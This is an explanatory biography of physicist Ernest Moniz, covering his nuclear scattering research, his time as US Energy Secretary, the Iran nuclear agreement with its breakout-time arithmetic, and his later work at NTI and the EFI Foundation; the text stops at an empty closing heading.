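# Ernest Moniz: MIT physicist, US Secretary of Energy and former chief executive of the Nuclear Threat Initiative

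## How did a nuclear physicist come to make energy and weapons policy?

Ernest Moniz (born 1944) is an American nuclear physicist who was US Secretary of Energy from 2013 to 2017 and negotiated the technical terms of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He is now chairman and chief executive of the EFI Foundation, a non-profit energy policy group (EFI Foundation, *The Big Ideas Podcast*, November 2026). He is also professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and special adviser to its president. He ran the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, from June 2017 until Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army, replaced him as chief executive on 17 November 2025. NTI (2025) announced that he would stay on as co-chair of the board. The board list of 31 July 2026 in NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives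 his title as "Co-Chair and CEO Emeritus", which could mean that he still co-chairs the board or that both titles are now honorary.

### Electrons, mesons and nuclei

Moniz grew up in Fall River, Massachusetts, the grandson of immigrants from the Azores. He earned a physics degree at Boston College in 1966 and a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford in 1972, with a thesis that AllGov's *Officials* lists as "On the Interaction of High Energy Particles with Nuclei". He studied how electrons and mesons behave when they strike atomic nuclei at intermediate energies, around a few hundred million electronvolts (MeV). At that energy a projectile can knock a single proton or neutron out of a nucleus but cannot resolve the quarks inside. Electrons interact through the electromagnetic force, which is well understood, and hardly disturb the rest of the nucleus. Mesons, such as the pion, interact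 through the strong force that holds nuclei together, so their collisions reveal more about that force but are harder to interpret.

An experiment from 1971, before Moniz had finished his doctorate, shows how the electron method works. For *Nuclear Fermi Momenta from Quasielastic Electron Scattering*, Moniz, Sick and colleagues fired 500 MeV electrons from a Stanford accelerator at nine kinds of nucleus, from lithium to lead, and recorded how much energy the electrons scattered at 60 degrees had lost.

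Consider first a lone proton at rest. An electron that bounces off it at 60 degrees always loses the same energy, about 105 MeV, and a plot of energy losses shows one sharp line. Inside a nucleus the protons and neutrons (together, nucleons) are already moving. An electron loses more energy when it kicks a nucleon in the direction the nucleon was already going, and less when it kicks against the motion. The sharp line spreads into a hump, the quasi-elastic peak. In the simple non-relativistic form that the 1971 analysis used, the energy loss ω is

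ω = q²/2M + (k·q)/M + ε

q is the momentum the electron transfers, M the nucleon's mass, k the nucleon's momentum before the collision, and ε an average energy that accounts for the nucleon's interaction with its neighbours. The first term and ε determine the peak's position. The middle term determines its width, because k can point along q, against it or anywhere in between.

Calculating a momentum from the width requires a model of the nucleus, and Moniz used the simplest, the Fermi gas. No two identical nucleons can occupy the same state, so they fill the momentum states from zero up to a maximum, the Fermi momentum k_F. The middle term therefore ranges from −k_F·q/M to +k_F·q/M, and the width of the peak is proportional to k_F.

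Liu, Ma and Wang's *Nuclear Fermi Momenta of 2H, 27Al and 56Fe* (2021) quotes the 1971 values as 221 ± 5 MeV/c for carbon and 265 ± 5 MeV/c for lead. (MeV/c is a unit of momentum used in particle physics.) The fastest nucleons in carbon therefore move at more than a fifth of the speed of light. With q at about 457 MeV/c, the formula gives a peak roughly 215 MeV wide at its base for carbon and roughly 260 MeV wide for lead.

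Two things support the result beyond the quality of the fit. Moniz and colleagues did not adjust the overall size of the peak, so once they had fixed its position, the Fermi momentum alone had to reproduce both its height and its width. They could also check the Fermi momentum independently, because it is the maximum momentum in a Fermi gas and can be calculated from the gas's density. The density of nuclear matter, which other physicists had inferred from elastic scattering, gives 270 MeV/c. The measured value for lead is 2 per cent lower, which the 1971 paper attributes to the less dense surface of the nucleus. Across the nine targets, the Fermi momentum rose from lithium to calcium and levelled off from nickel onwards, as expected if heavy nuclei all have about the same density.

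The calculation underestimated how often electrons scattered with large energy losses. The paper's suggested corrections included a more realistic spread of momenta that allowed for close pairs of nucleons, which later experiments supported. *Quasielastic Lepton-Nucleus Scattering and the Correlated Fermi Gas Model* (Bhattacharya, Carey and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 20 per cent of nucleons exceed the Fermi momentum, nearly all of them in short-lived pairs of a neutron and a proton, and adds these high-momentum nucleons to the model.

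The work has been used longest in a neighbouring field, neutrino physics. Neutrinos interact so rarely that experimenters need tonnes of carbon, water or iron to detect them, and the collisions they observe are with nucleons moving inside nuclei. In 1972 R. A. Smith and Moniz extended the Fermi gas calculation to these collisions. They replaced the electromagnetic force with the weak force and ruled out collisions that would push the struck nucleon into a state another nucleon already fills. The Smith–Moniz model suits simulation programs because it is quick to compute and needs only two numbers for each nucleus. *The nuance Neutrino Simulation, and the Future* describes one such program, which uses the model as its framework for quasi-elastic reactions, and *Recent Measurements of Neutrino-Nucleus Quasi-Elastic Scattering* (2011) reports that most experiments were still using it four decades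 after its publication.

Better descriptions have since partly replaced it. *Neutrinos and their interactions with matter* (2022) describes a 1990s version in which the maximum momentum varies with density from the centre of the nucleus to its edge. But the 1971 numbers are still used. In *Removal Energies and Final State Interaction in Lepton Nucleus Scattering*, Bodek and Cai (2018) note that simulation programs usually take their Fermi momenta from Moniz's analysis, and they found his values consistent with their own for every nucleus except lead.

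The energy term is the weaker part of such models. Physicists studying neutrino oscillation, the change of one type of neutrino into another, must infer each neutrino's energy from what comes out of the collision. Bodek and Cai estimated that an error of 20 MeV in the energy needed to remove a nucleon would shift the inferred difference in squared neutrino masses, about 2.4 × 10⁻³ eV², by 0.03 × 10⁻³ eV². An error of 20 MeV/c in the Fermi momentum would shift it by a sixth as much.

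### From an accelerator to the Department of Energy

Moniz joined the MIT physics faculty in 1973. From 1983 to 1991 he directed the Bates Linear Accelerator Center, an electron-beam laboratory north of Boston that MIT ran with money from the US Department of Energy (DOE). That job was probably his main preparation for Washington, since the director of a federally funded laboratory has to defend its budget there. He headed the physics department from 1991 to 1995, then was associate director for science at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until 1997. After briefly heading the department again, he was under secretary of energy from October 1997 to January 2001.

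Congress created DOE in 1977 from several agencies, including successors to the wartime atomic bomb project, and it inherited their laboratories and weapons work. It runs seventeen national laboratories, maintains the country's nuclear warheads, funds energy research and much of American physics, and cleans up old weapons factories. Despite its name, it doesn't own most of the country's power stations and oil wells, which belong to private companies. A physicist who moves from running an accelerator to overseeing weapons laboratories therefore stays with the same institution. AllGov lists the offices under Moniz as science, fossil energy, efficiency and renewables, nuclear energy, environmental clean-up and radioactive waste; NTI's biography, *Ernest J. Moniz*, adds nuclear security.

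The main problem in nuclear security was maintaining warheads without testing them. The United States has observed a moratorium on explosive tests since 1992, but warheads still age as their plutonium decays, their high explosives change chemically, and their metals corrode. DOE's answer was stockpile stewardship, which keeps warheads reliable through experiments and computer simulation. Each year, technicians dismantle a sample of weapons and inspect the components. Physicists study separate stages of a detonation in the laboratory, for instance by taking X-ray pictures of an implosion in which a harmless metal replaces the plutonium. They feed the results into computer models of the whole weapon and check those models against records of the country's thousand or so tests from before the moratorium.

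Simulations become less reliable as warheads move further from the conditions of the old tests, which happens each year as parts age or are replaced. Supporters of stewardship responded that they would learn more about how warheads work from faster computers and better experiments than they had from testing. DOE therefore committed to building some of the largest computers in the world. Moniz received the Seymour Cray industry recognition award in 1998 for what NTI describes as vision and leadership in advancing scientific simulation. In late 1999, weeks after the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, he led a thirty-day review of stewardship for Energy Secretary Bill Richardson. The reviewers judged the programme on track but found its staff under strain from tight resources and new security rules.

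His other weapons task was in Russia. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left hundreds of tonnes of bomb material in poorly guarded stores, and Moniz served as DOE's special negotiator on its disposal. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235. Blending it with ordinary uranium brings it down to the 4 or 5 per cent that power reactors use, and reversing that would require an enrichment plant. Under a 1993 agreement, the United States bought 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium after Russia had diluted it, and the last shipment arrived in 2013. Blending isotopes doesn't work for plutonium, because almost any mixture of them can make a bomb. In 2000 the two governments each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, chiefly by burning it in reactors, but Russia suspended that agreement in 2016 before the work was done.

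### The MIT studies of nuclear power, coal and gas

Moniz returned to MIT in 2001 and made energy technology and policy his main research subject. The best-known results were the "Future of" studies, in which engineers, economists and political scientists examined what it would take for one energy source to play a large part in a world that limits carbon emissions.

*The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003), a study Moniz led with the MIT chemist and former CIA director John Deutch, began from a scenario in which world nuclear capacity roughly tripled, to 1,000 gigawatts, by 2050. It estimated that electricity from a new American reactor would cost 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.2 cents from coal, and concluded that nuclear power could not compete unless builders cut their costs and governments put a price on carbon. The study recommended a tax credit of 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for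 the first few new plants, to find out whether companies could build them at a tolerable price.

They also recommended using reactor fuel once and then storing it, rather than reprocessing it to recover plutonium for reuse. Reprocessing costs more and puts weapons-usable material into commerce. Moniz has stayed close to that position since. In his last year as NTI's chief executive, the organization was campaigning against reprocessing on the same two grounds.

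Congress passed a very similar credit, of 1.8 cents, in 2005. The industry's plans from that period produced only two large reactors, both in Georgia, which were finished years late and far over budget. World nuclear capacity has grown little since 2003. The study was right about the economics but overestimated what a modest subsidy could change.

*The Future of Coal* (2007), also led by Deutch and Moniz, assumed that the world would keep burning coal because it was cheap and plentiful. It therefore called for governments to pay for large demonstrations of carbon capture, in which a plant traps its carbon dioxide and pumps it underground.

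Moniz was the founding director of the MIT Energy Initiative (MITEI), which MIT set up in 2006 and which came to involve more than a quarter of the faculty. AllGov reports that BP, Shell, Eni and Saudi Aramco each gave it up to $25 million. According to NTI, each company got its own research portfolio and also supported a common programme.

*The Future of Natural Gas* (2011) came out of MITEI in the middle of the shale boom. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which drillers crack rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas, had made American gas abundant and cheap. A modern gas plant emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same electricity, and many American gas plants stood idle for much of the day. The study's most immediate recommendation was to run them more and old coal plants less, which it estimated could cut the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions by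 about a fifth without new construction. It also called for drillers to disclose the contents of fracturing fluids, and described shale's environmental problems as "challenging but manageable". It presented gas as a bridge to cleaner sources, which would have to replace it under strict enough carbon limits, and so recommended that governments keep paying for research on those sources.

### The dispute over industry money

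The gas study's sponsors included the American Clean Skies Foundation, a non-profit that the gas industry had created. In March 2013 the Public Accountability Initiative, a watchdog group, accused the study's leaders of conflicts of interest and pointed out that Moniz had joined the board of ICF International, a consulting firm with oil and gas clients, shortly before the study was published. The journalist Paul Thacker revisited the case in the *BMJ* in 2022 and compared fossil fuel companies' gifts to universities with the tobacco industry's funding of research.

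The published study names its sponsors and outside advisers and assigns responsibility for the findings to the MIT authors alone. This disclosure rules out hidden funding, but it doesn't resolve the harder complaint that sponsors can, without changing the text, affect which questions researchers ask and what they treat as a side issue.

The study's treatment of methane is the place to look for such an effect. Methane is the main component of natural gas, and over twenty years it warms the planet about eighty times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so leakage of a few per cent can cancel gas's advantage over coal. Two months before the MIT study appeared, Robert Howarth of Cornell University and colleagues estimated that between 3.6 and 7.9 per cent of a shale well's gas escapes over its lifetime, enough to make shale gas worse than coal over twenty years. The MIT study was much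 more favourable to gas. In 2018 a team led by the Environmental Defense Fund published measurements that put leakage at 2.3 per cent of US production, well above the government's figure and below Howarth's range. At that rate, replacing coal with gas still helps the climate, but less than a comparison of smokestack emissions suggests. Little in this record suggests that the sponsors bought a conclusion, but the study understated the uncertainty about leaks in a way that suited them.

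President Barack Obama nominated Moniz as energy secretary on 4 March 2013. Some environmental groups opposed him because he supported nuclear power and saw fracked gas as a bridge away from coal. Others objected to his ties to industry. AllGov lists posts as a director or adviser at USEC, a uranium enrichment company (2002–2004), BP (2005–2011) and General Electric (from 2006). The USEC post was closely related to his earlier government work, since USEC was the American agent that bought the diluted Russian uranium. He had also advised an oil research centre in Saudi Arabia.

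Obama cited the same experience of working with industry as one reason for choosing Moniz. Unlike his predecessor Steven Chu, also a physicist, Moniz had already spent years in government, including more than three as under secretary of the department he was about to lead. Senators seem to have given that government experience more weight than his seats on company boards, and they confirmed him by 97 votes to 0 on 16 May.

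## What did he do as Secretary of Energy, and how did the Iran agreement work?

Moniz took office on 21 May 2013 and reorganised the Department of Energy within two months. He put one under secretary in charge of both science and energy technology, so that laboratory results would reach the offices that develop power plants, batteries and fuels. A second under secretary took charge of management and of cleaning up old weapons sites. In *A Conversation With Ernest J. Moniz*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2016, he said the clean-up cost $6 billion a year and that he expected it to last perhaps another fifty years.

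In January 2014 Obama ordered the first Quadrennial Energy Review, a government-wide study of energy policy, and Moniz's new policy office did the analysis. The first volume (April 2015) covered pipelines, power lines and storage, and the second (January 2017) covered electricity. Congress acted on part of the first volume within months by authorising up to $2 billion to modernise the country's emergency oil reserve. At the Paris climate conference in November 2015, twenty governments launched Mission Innovation and promised to double their spending on clean energy research within five years. For the United States that meant going from $6.4 billion to $12.8 billion by 2021, but Congress did not provide the money.

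Moniz also pushed for exascale computers, which perform a billion billion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. DOE wanted them for stockpile stewardship and for climate, materials and medical research. In November 2014 he announced $325 million for two intermediate machines, Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Livermore, and about $100 million for research towards exascale. Oak Ridge's Frontier reached exascale speed in 2022, five years after he left office, and Livermore's El Capitan followed in 2024.

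### Why the talks needed a physicist

Iran had been negotiating with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany since 2013. By early 2015 it was clear that Iran would have to shrink its nuclear programme to get relief from sanctions, but the two sides had not settled how. Ali Akbar Salehi, head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, would have to carry out the cuts. He was a former foreign minister with a doctorate in nuclear engineering from MIT. Moniz told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he doubted an agreement was possible without Salehi. In February 2015 Obama sent Moniz to join Secretary of State John Kerry in the talks, where Moniz would be Salehi's counterpart.

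By Moniz's account, he and Salehi needed no more than about two sessions to identify each side's essential requirements and see that they were compatible. Obama had specified two or three results he had to have and let the negotiators decide how to achieve them. One was a breakout time of at least a year, meaning that Iran would need at least that long to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a country runs, how good they are and how much enriched uranium it already holds, so Moniz could accept more of one in return for less of another. Salehi could use that flexibility to keep a programme he could defend in Tehran.

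Nine DOE sites supported the talks. In PBS News Hour's *Moniz breaks down challenges of nuclear talks with Iran* (2026), Moniz said he used the time difference between Switzerland and California to have laboratory scientists run analyses for him. He said his training helped mainly because he knew which questions to ask. The negotiators announced a framework in Lausanne on 2 April 2015. After a final round of nineteen straight days in Vienna, they completed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July.

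### What Iran agreed to

Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. To enrich it, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin the gas in centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and a pipe draws off the gas nearer the centre, which is a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in cascades, where each stage feeds the next. The same cascades can make reactor fuel at 4 per cent uranium-235 or bomb material at 90 per cent.

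The agreement ran to 159 pages, and its limits expired at different times.

| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) machines enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | No more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level | 15 years |
| Fordow | No enrichment and no uranium on the site | 15 years |
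| Centrifuge manufacture | Monitoring by inspectors | 20 years |
| Uranium supply chain | Monitoring by inspectors | 25 years |
| Arak | Removal of the reactor's spent fuel from Iran | Life of the reactor |

Fordow mattered because Iran had built it inside a mountain, where it would be hard to bomb. Iran kept 1,044 centrifuges there but was not allowed to use them on uranium. The reactor under construction at Arak offered another route to a bomb because it would have produced a lot of plutonium each year. Iran removed the vessel that holds the core and filled it with cement. A group led by the United States and China oversaw a new design that would produce about a tenth as much plutonium. Iran also had to keep its stock of heavy water, which such reactors need, below 130 tonnes. When it had too much, the United States bought 32 tonnes for about $8.5 million and used some of it to upgrade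 a research facility at Oak Ridge.

For verification, Iran accepted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. Moniz describes this commitment as permanent, but Iran began to apply the protocol provisionally and promised to seek ratification from its parliament within eight years. The agreement also set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over access, a deadline that no other country has. If Iran refused access, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the IAEA, a commission of the parties had 7 more to rule on it, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. Iran also gave up, with no expiry date, several kinds of research that are useful for designing a weapon but that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid.

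### Where the one-year breakout time comes from

The effort of enrichment has its own unit, the separative work unit (SWU). The standard formula for the work S is

S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

P, T and F are the masses in kilograms of the enriched product, the depleted leftovers (tails) and the starting material (feed), and p, t and f are their fractions of uranium-235.

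The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a state to make a bomb. At 90 per cent enrichment, 27.8 kg of uranium contains that much. With natural uranium as the feed and 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the tails, the formula gives 193 SWU for each kilogram, or about 5,360 SWU for one bomb.

The JCPOA allowed 5,060 working centrifuges. Outside analysts usually estimate from the IAEA's production figures that an IR-1 centrifuge does between 0.8 and 1 SWU a year. At 0.9, the permitted machines could do about 4,550 SWU a year, so the 5,360 SWU needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium would take 1.18 years, or 14 months.

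But Iran could have started with its permitted stockpile of enriched uranium as well as natural uranium. The 300 kg of hexafluoride it was allowed contains 203 kg of uranium at 3.67 per cent, and feeding that in first saves about 940 SWU. The remaining 4,420 SWU would take a little under twelve months, or between about ten and a half and thirteen months using the higher and lower estimates of the centrifuge's output. The official figure of one year is therefore a fair central estimate, but the administration presented it as a guaranteed minimum, and the time could have been slightly shorter.

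Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges and, by Moniz's count, held 12,000 kg of enriched uranium. Making a bomb from reactor-grade uranium takes about 1,460 SWU, because most of the enrichment has already been done. By the same arithmetic, Iran's centrifuges could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in two months. Halving the number of centrifuges alone would have extended that to about four months, and cutting the stockpile to 300 kg alone would have extended it to six. Doing both extended it to about twelve months. That is a gain of about ten months, the same as the figure given by Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist who interviewed Moniz for CFR.

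The calculation leaves out the time Iran would have lost rearranging its cascades and the time it would have needed to build a weapon around the uranium. It also leaves out the thousands of centrifuges Iran had in storage under IAEA seal, which could have shortened the timeline. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that was sceptical of the deal, estimated about seven months if Iran quickly reinstalled its better machines.

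### The objections and his replies

Critics most often objected to the expiry dates. *Don't Rely on Iran's Good Intentions*, published by the national security publication *The Cipher Brief*, warned that ordinary safeguards would not stop Iran from extracting plutonium once the main restrictions lapsed after fifteen years. Moniz answered this objection in *The 15-minute interview* (Mecklin, 2015), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He argued that Iran was already a threshold state, so the choice was between facing a large programme "essentially tomorrow", with little verification, and perhaps facing one after fifteen years, with much better verification and a united group of world powers.

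That is a good answer to anyone who preferred no deal, but a weaker one to someone who wanted a longer deal. It also leaves out that the limit on centrifuge numbers ended after ten years, so breakout time would have started to shrink before the fifteen years were up. Still, the opponents were asking for more than any country had ever conceded. The Harvard arms control scholar Steven Miller, quoted in Carnegie Endowment (2025), said that no other state had willingly accepted as many constraints or as much transparency.

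A more technical complaint about the 24 days was that Iran could clean up a secret site before inspectors arrived. Moniz told Mecklin that inspectors would find remnants of nuclear activity after 24 days or even longer, and that he could explain more of his reasons to Congress in classified sessions. He also cited a letter from 29 scientists and engineers that praised the access rules. Uranium does leave particles that are very hard to remove, but his assurance and the letter were both about work with nuclear material. Testing conventional explosives or modelling a bomb on a computer could leave much less evidence.

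Others objected that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Moniz replied that the JCPOA deliberately dealt with the gravest threat first, just as Ronald Reagan had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union while the two countries fought through proxies. American sanctions over the other issues stayed in place. Iran would also recover more than $50 billion of frozen money. Moniz thought most of it would meet domestic needs, but some would go to the military, and the United States would have to help Israel and the Gulf states push back.

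### Withdrawal, 60 per cent enrichment and war

The agreement took effect on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts. Iran's heavy water went slightly over the limit twice that year. Otherwise the agency found Iran within the main limits until the middle of 2019, a year after President Donald Trump withdrew the United States and began to restore sanctions. For about three and a half years, then, the deal kept Iran under inspection and roughly a year from having enough uranium for a bomb, as Moniz had promised.

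Trump could leave without asking Congress because Obama had never submitted the JCPOA as a treaty. Iran began to exceed the limits on stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April it started enriching to 60 per cent. Carnegie Endowment (2021) quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying that "only countries making bombs are reaching this level".

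By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Making enough 90 per cent uranium for one bomb takes about 43 kg of that material and 90 separative work units (SWU), less than 2 per cent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the JCPOA allowed could do this in a week, and by 2025 Iran had many better ones.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Moniz told CNN that day that Natanz looked "pretty much obliterated" but that the damage underground at Fordow was still unclear, according to NTI's *Statement of Christine Wormuth on U.S-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*. Three weeks later, in an interview with Chaffee (2025), *Key JCPOA Negotiator Talks Prospects for New Deal*, he argued that the strikes "did not eliminate" Iran's ability to build a weapon, because it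 probably still had most of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had argued that Iran could no longer turn this uranium into metal, a necessary step in making a weapon, because the strikes had destroyed the plant at Isfahan. Moniz answered that Iran could rebuild such a plant without much effort, if it didn't already have another.

He has also stressed to both Chaffee and PBS News Hour that uranium enriched to 60 per cent can fuel a bomb, though a heavier one. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, this is technically possible, but Iran would be far more likely to enrich to 90 per cent first. If so, destroying centrifuges bought more time than Moniz's remarks suggest.

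Britain, France and Germany restored United Nations sanctions in September 2025, over the objections of Russia and China, and the JCPOA reached its "termination day" on 18 October. Moniz had expected these countries to stay united after the agreement's limits expired, but they split before then.

Talks on a replacement were under way in Geneva on 26 February 2026, and WBUR's *Inside the breakdown of U.S.-Iran nuclear talks* (2026) described a deal as tantalisingly close. Two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. The Arms Control Association counters with Grossi's statement that the IAEA saw no structured weapons programme, and with testimony from Trump's own director of national intelligence that Iran had not tried to rebuild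 its enrichment capability.

In June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them sixty days to negotiate details. It called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), and for the United States to waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Moniz told PBS News Hour that locating and diluting the 60 per cent material should come first, under IAEA supervision. He doubted that anyone could write an adequate agreement in sixty days, because Iran would exploit any ambiguity. He also wanted inspectors to have at least the access to undeclared sites that they had in 2015. The number of centrifuges would still matter after dilution, because diluting 440 kg to 3.67 per cent with natural uranium would produce nearly nine tonnes, more than forty times what the JCPOA allowed.

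His doubts about the timetable were justified. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that talks were still stalled in early December, with an American naval blockade in place and the two sides exchanging strikes. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year.

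Moniz told Chaffee that Iran would never have produced so much highly enriched uranium with the JCPOA in force. That is surely right for as long as Iran complied, and the limit on enrichment level would have run until early 2031. Nobody can know whether Iran would have complied that long if the United States had stayed. But the collapse does show that the rollback was easy to undo. Iran kept its engineers and much of its equipment, and it raised enrichment from 3.67 to 60 per cent in under two years. The loss of inspection may prove more damaging. In an interview with the podcast Decouple, Moniz ranked the inspection rules above the limits on technology, and the present uncertainty about where Iran's uranium is supports him.

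### A shared fuel cycle for the Gulf

Moniz proposes that Iran and its Arab neighbours divide up the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to storing spent fuel. Each country would host one part, so that none would control enough of it to make a bomb alone. In *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Radioactive Questions*, an article for *The Economist*, Moniz (2026) names Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iran as the core members. He would add a regional investment fund to rebuild Iran, which he hopes would appeal to the Revolutionary Guards' commercial interests. The newspaper Iran Daily describes one version of the proposal that puts the enrichment plant on an island in the Gulf, under the United Nations or a multinational body.

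Moniz recalls that Iran raised the idea of multinational enrichment in 2015, when he thought it premature, and physicists at Princeton published a plan for it that same year. In May 2025, Iran offered a consortium with the Saudis and Emiratis, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. Weeks later the Trump administration made a counter-offer that would have let Iran keep enriching at low levels only until it began to benefit from a regional arrangement, Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025) reported in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*.

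The two governments therefore meant different things by "consortium". Iran wanted partners in its own enrichment, while Washington wanted enrichment moved out of Iran. Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, note that negotiators tend to propose a consortium whenever talks stall on this question. An island plant would settle the question in Washington's favour. Iran Daily expects Tehran to object to parts of the plan, while still finding the broader idea worth serious consideration.

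Moniz's precedent for a Gulf consortium is Urenco, the company through which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany have enriched uranium together since the early 1970s. It has worked well commercially, and none of the three countries has used it to build a bomb. But the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for one of its Dutch contractors, and Iran's IR-1 centrifuge derives from those designs. A Gulf consortium would need to prevent its own members from getting access to its technology, and they trust one another much less than Urenco's founders did.

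The proposal has become more pressing because of Saudi Arabia, which signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 2026. The agreement gives the Saudis a possible path to enrichment, and their crown prince said in 2018 that the country would follow suit if Iran got a bomb. Moniz would accept Saudi enrichment only under verification as strong as the JCPOA's, and he saw no sign that the agreement required it.

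## What did he do at the Energy Futures Initiative and the Nuclear Threat Initiative?

Moniz left DOE in January 2017, and by June he was running two non-profit organisations. One was the Energy Futures Initiative (EFI), which he founded with Joseph Hezir and Melanie Kenderdine, who had headed DOE's finance and policy offices under him. EFI studies how to cut carbon emissions and is funded by foundations, companies and public bodies. The other was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which former senator Sam Nunn and the broadcaster Ted Turner had set up in 2001 to see whether a private group could reduce dangers that governments were neglecting. Moniz took over from Nunn as chief executive and, according to NTI, called it "a do tank as opposed to a think tank".

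A good example of what he meant, the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium, opened in Kazakhstan that August. A country that loses its fuel supplier for political reasons can buy from the bank, so it has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. The investor Warren Buffett committed $50 million through NTI, according to the organization, and governments contributed most of the rest.

### The Green Real Deal and bulk orders for reactors

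In February 2019 Democrats in Congress introduced the Green New Deal, a resolution calling for a ten-year mobilisation to meet all American power demand from zero-emission sources and to guarantee everyone a job. Moniz told NPR that the timetable was impractical and would drive away people whose support any climate policy needed. The next month he and Andy Karsner, an energy official under George W. Bush, proposed a "Green Real Deal", which EFI expanded into a framework that summer.

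The framework aimed for deep emissions cuts across the economy by the middle of the century, including in industry, farming and transport. It let each region choose its own mix of technologies, with nuclear power, carbon capture and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air among the options. It was also meant to win over workers in the old energy industries, and in 2020 EFI formed a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Moniz still argues this way in EFI Foundation's *One Conversation Drives Energy Innovation with Ernest J. Moniz* (2026), where his "big idea" is that security, affordability, innovation and equity belong in a single conversation.

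Keeping every option open lets a company cite a future technology as a reason to keep burning fossil fuels now. Moniz called for large demonstrations of carbon capture in 2007, but very few power plants used it in 2019.

Nuclear power has a similar problem. The first reactor of a new design costs the most, since engineers are still finishing the drawings and suppliers are making each part for the first time. Later copies get cheaper if builders repeat the design without long gaps, but no utility wants to pay for the first one. EFI's successor, the EFI Foundation, runs the Nuclear Scaling Initiative with NTI and the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. The initiative tries to solve this problem by bringing buyers together to place a bulk order for one design.

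NTI's report on 2025, *Meeting the Moment* (2026), describes work towards such orders in the United States and in Central and Eastern Europe. In February 2026 NTI launched a tool that rates 35 reactor designs on eight criteria, including cost, delivery time, security and waste. The initiative's goal is to add at least 50 gigawatts a year worldwide by the 2030s, compared with a little over 30 in the mid-1980s, the best years so far.

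### Gas money and the 2020 campaign against him

Moniz was criticised over industry funding at EFI, as he had been at MIT. In 2018 he joined the board of Southern Company, a large electricity and gas utility. Southern California Gas, a separate company, helped pay for a 2019 EFI study of how California could decarbonise. After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned to keep Moniz from returning to the cabinet, citing his ties to fossil fuel companies. Moniz had already argued, in making the case for the Green Real Deal, that the country could not decarbonise quickly without the utilities, unions and fuel companies that such critics wanted to shut out. Biden chose Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan, as energy secretary.

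The dispute resumed in 2024, when the EFI Foundation published a report that foresaw a continuing role for natural gas, as the 2011 MIT study had. Critics objected that the gas industry had helped fund the report. EFI states in its publications that it is editorially independent of its sponsors.

As at MIT, that answers a charge that sponsors dictated the findings, but they may still have influenced which questions the study concentrated on. The case for gas depends on how much methane leaks and what the gas replaces. Exported gas helps the climate if leakage is low and it replaces coal, but does harm if it replaces wind, solar or nuclear power. Readers can check how a study treats both questions, whoever paid for it. Still, Moniz had faced this criticism before, and he could have avoided most of it by funding work on gas with foundation money alone.

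NTI has similar but smaller conflicts of interest. In 2025 individuals gave 47 per cent of its income, foundations 31 per cent, companies 19 per cent and foreign governments 3 per cent. It takes no money from the US government. Its donors that year included the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation and Southern Company's foundation, both of which have an interest in new reactors. But NTI campaigns against reprocessing spent fuel, which parts of the nuclear industry want.

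### Why he thinks nuclear use has become likelier

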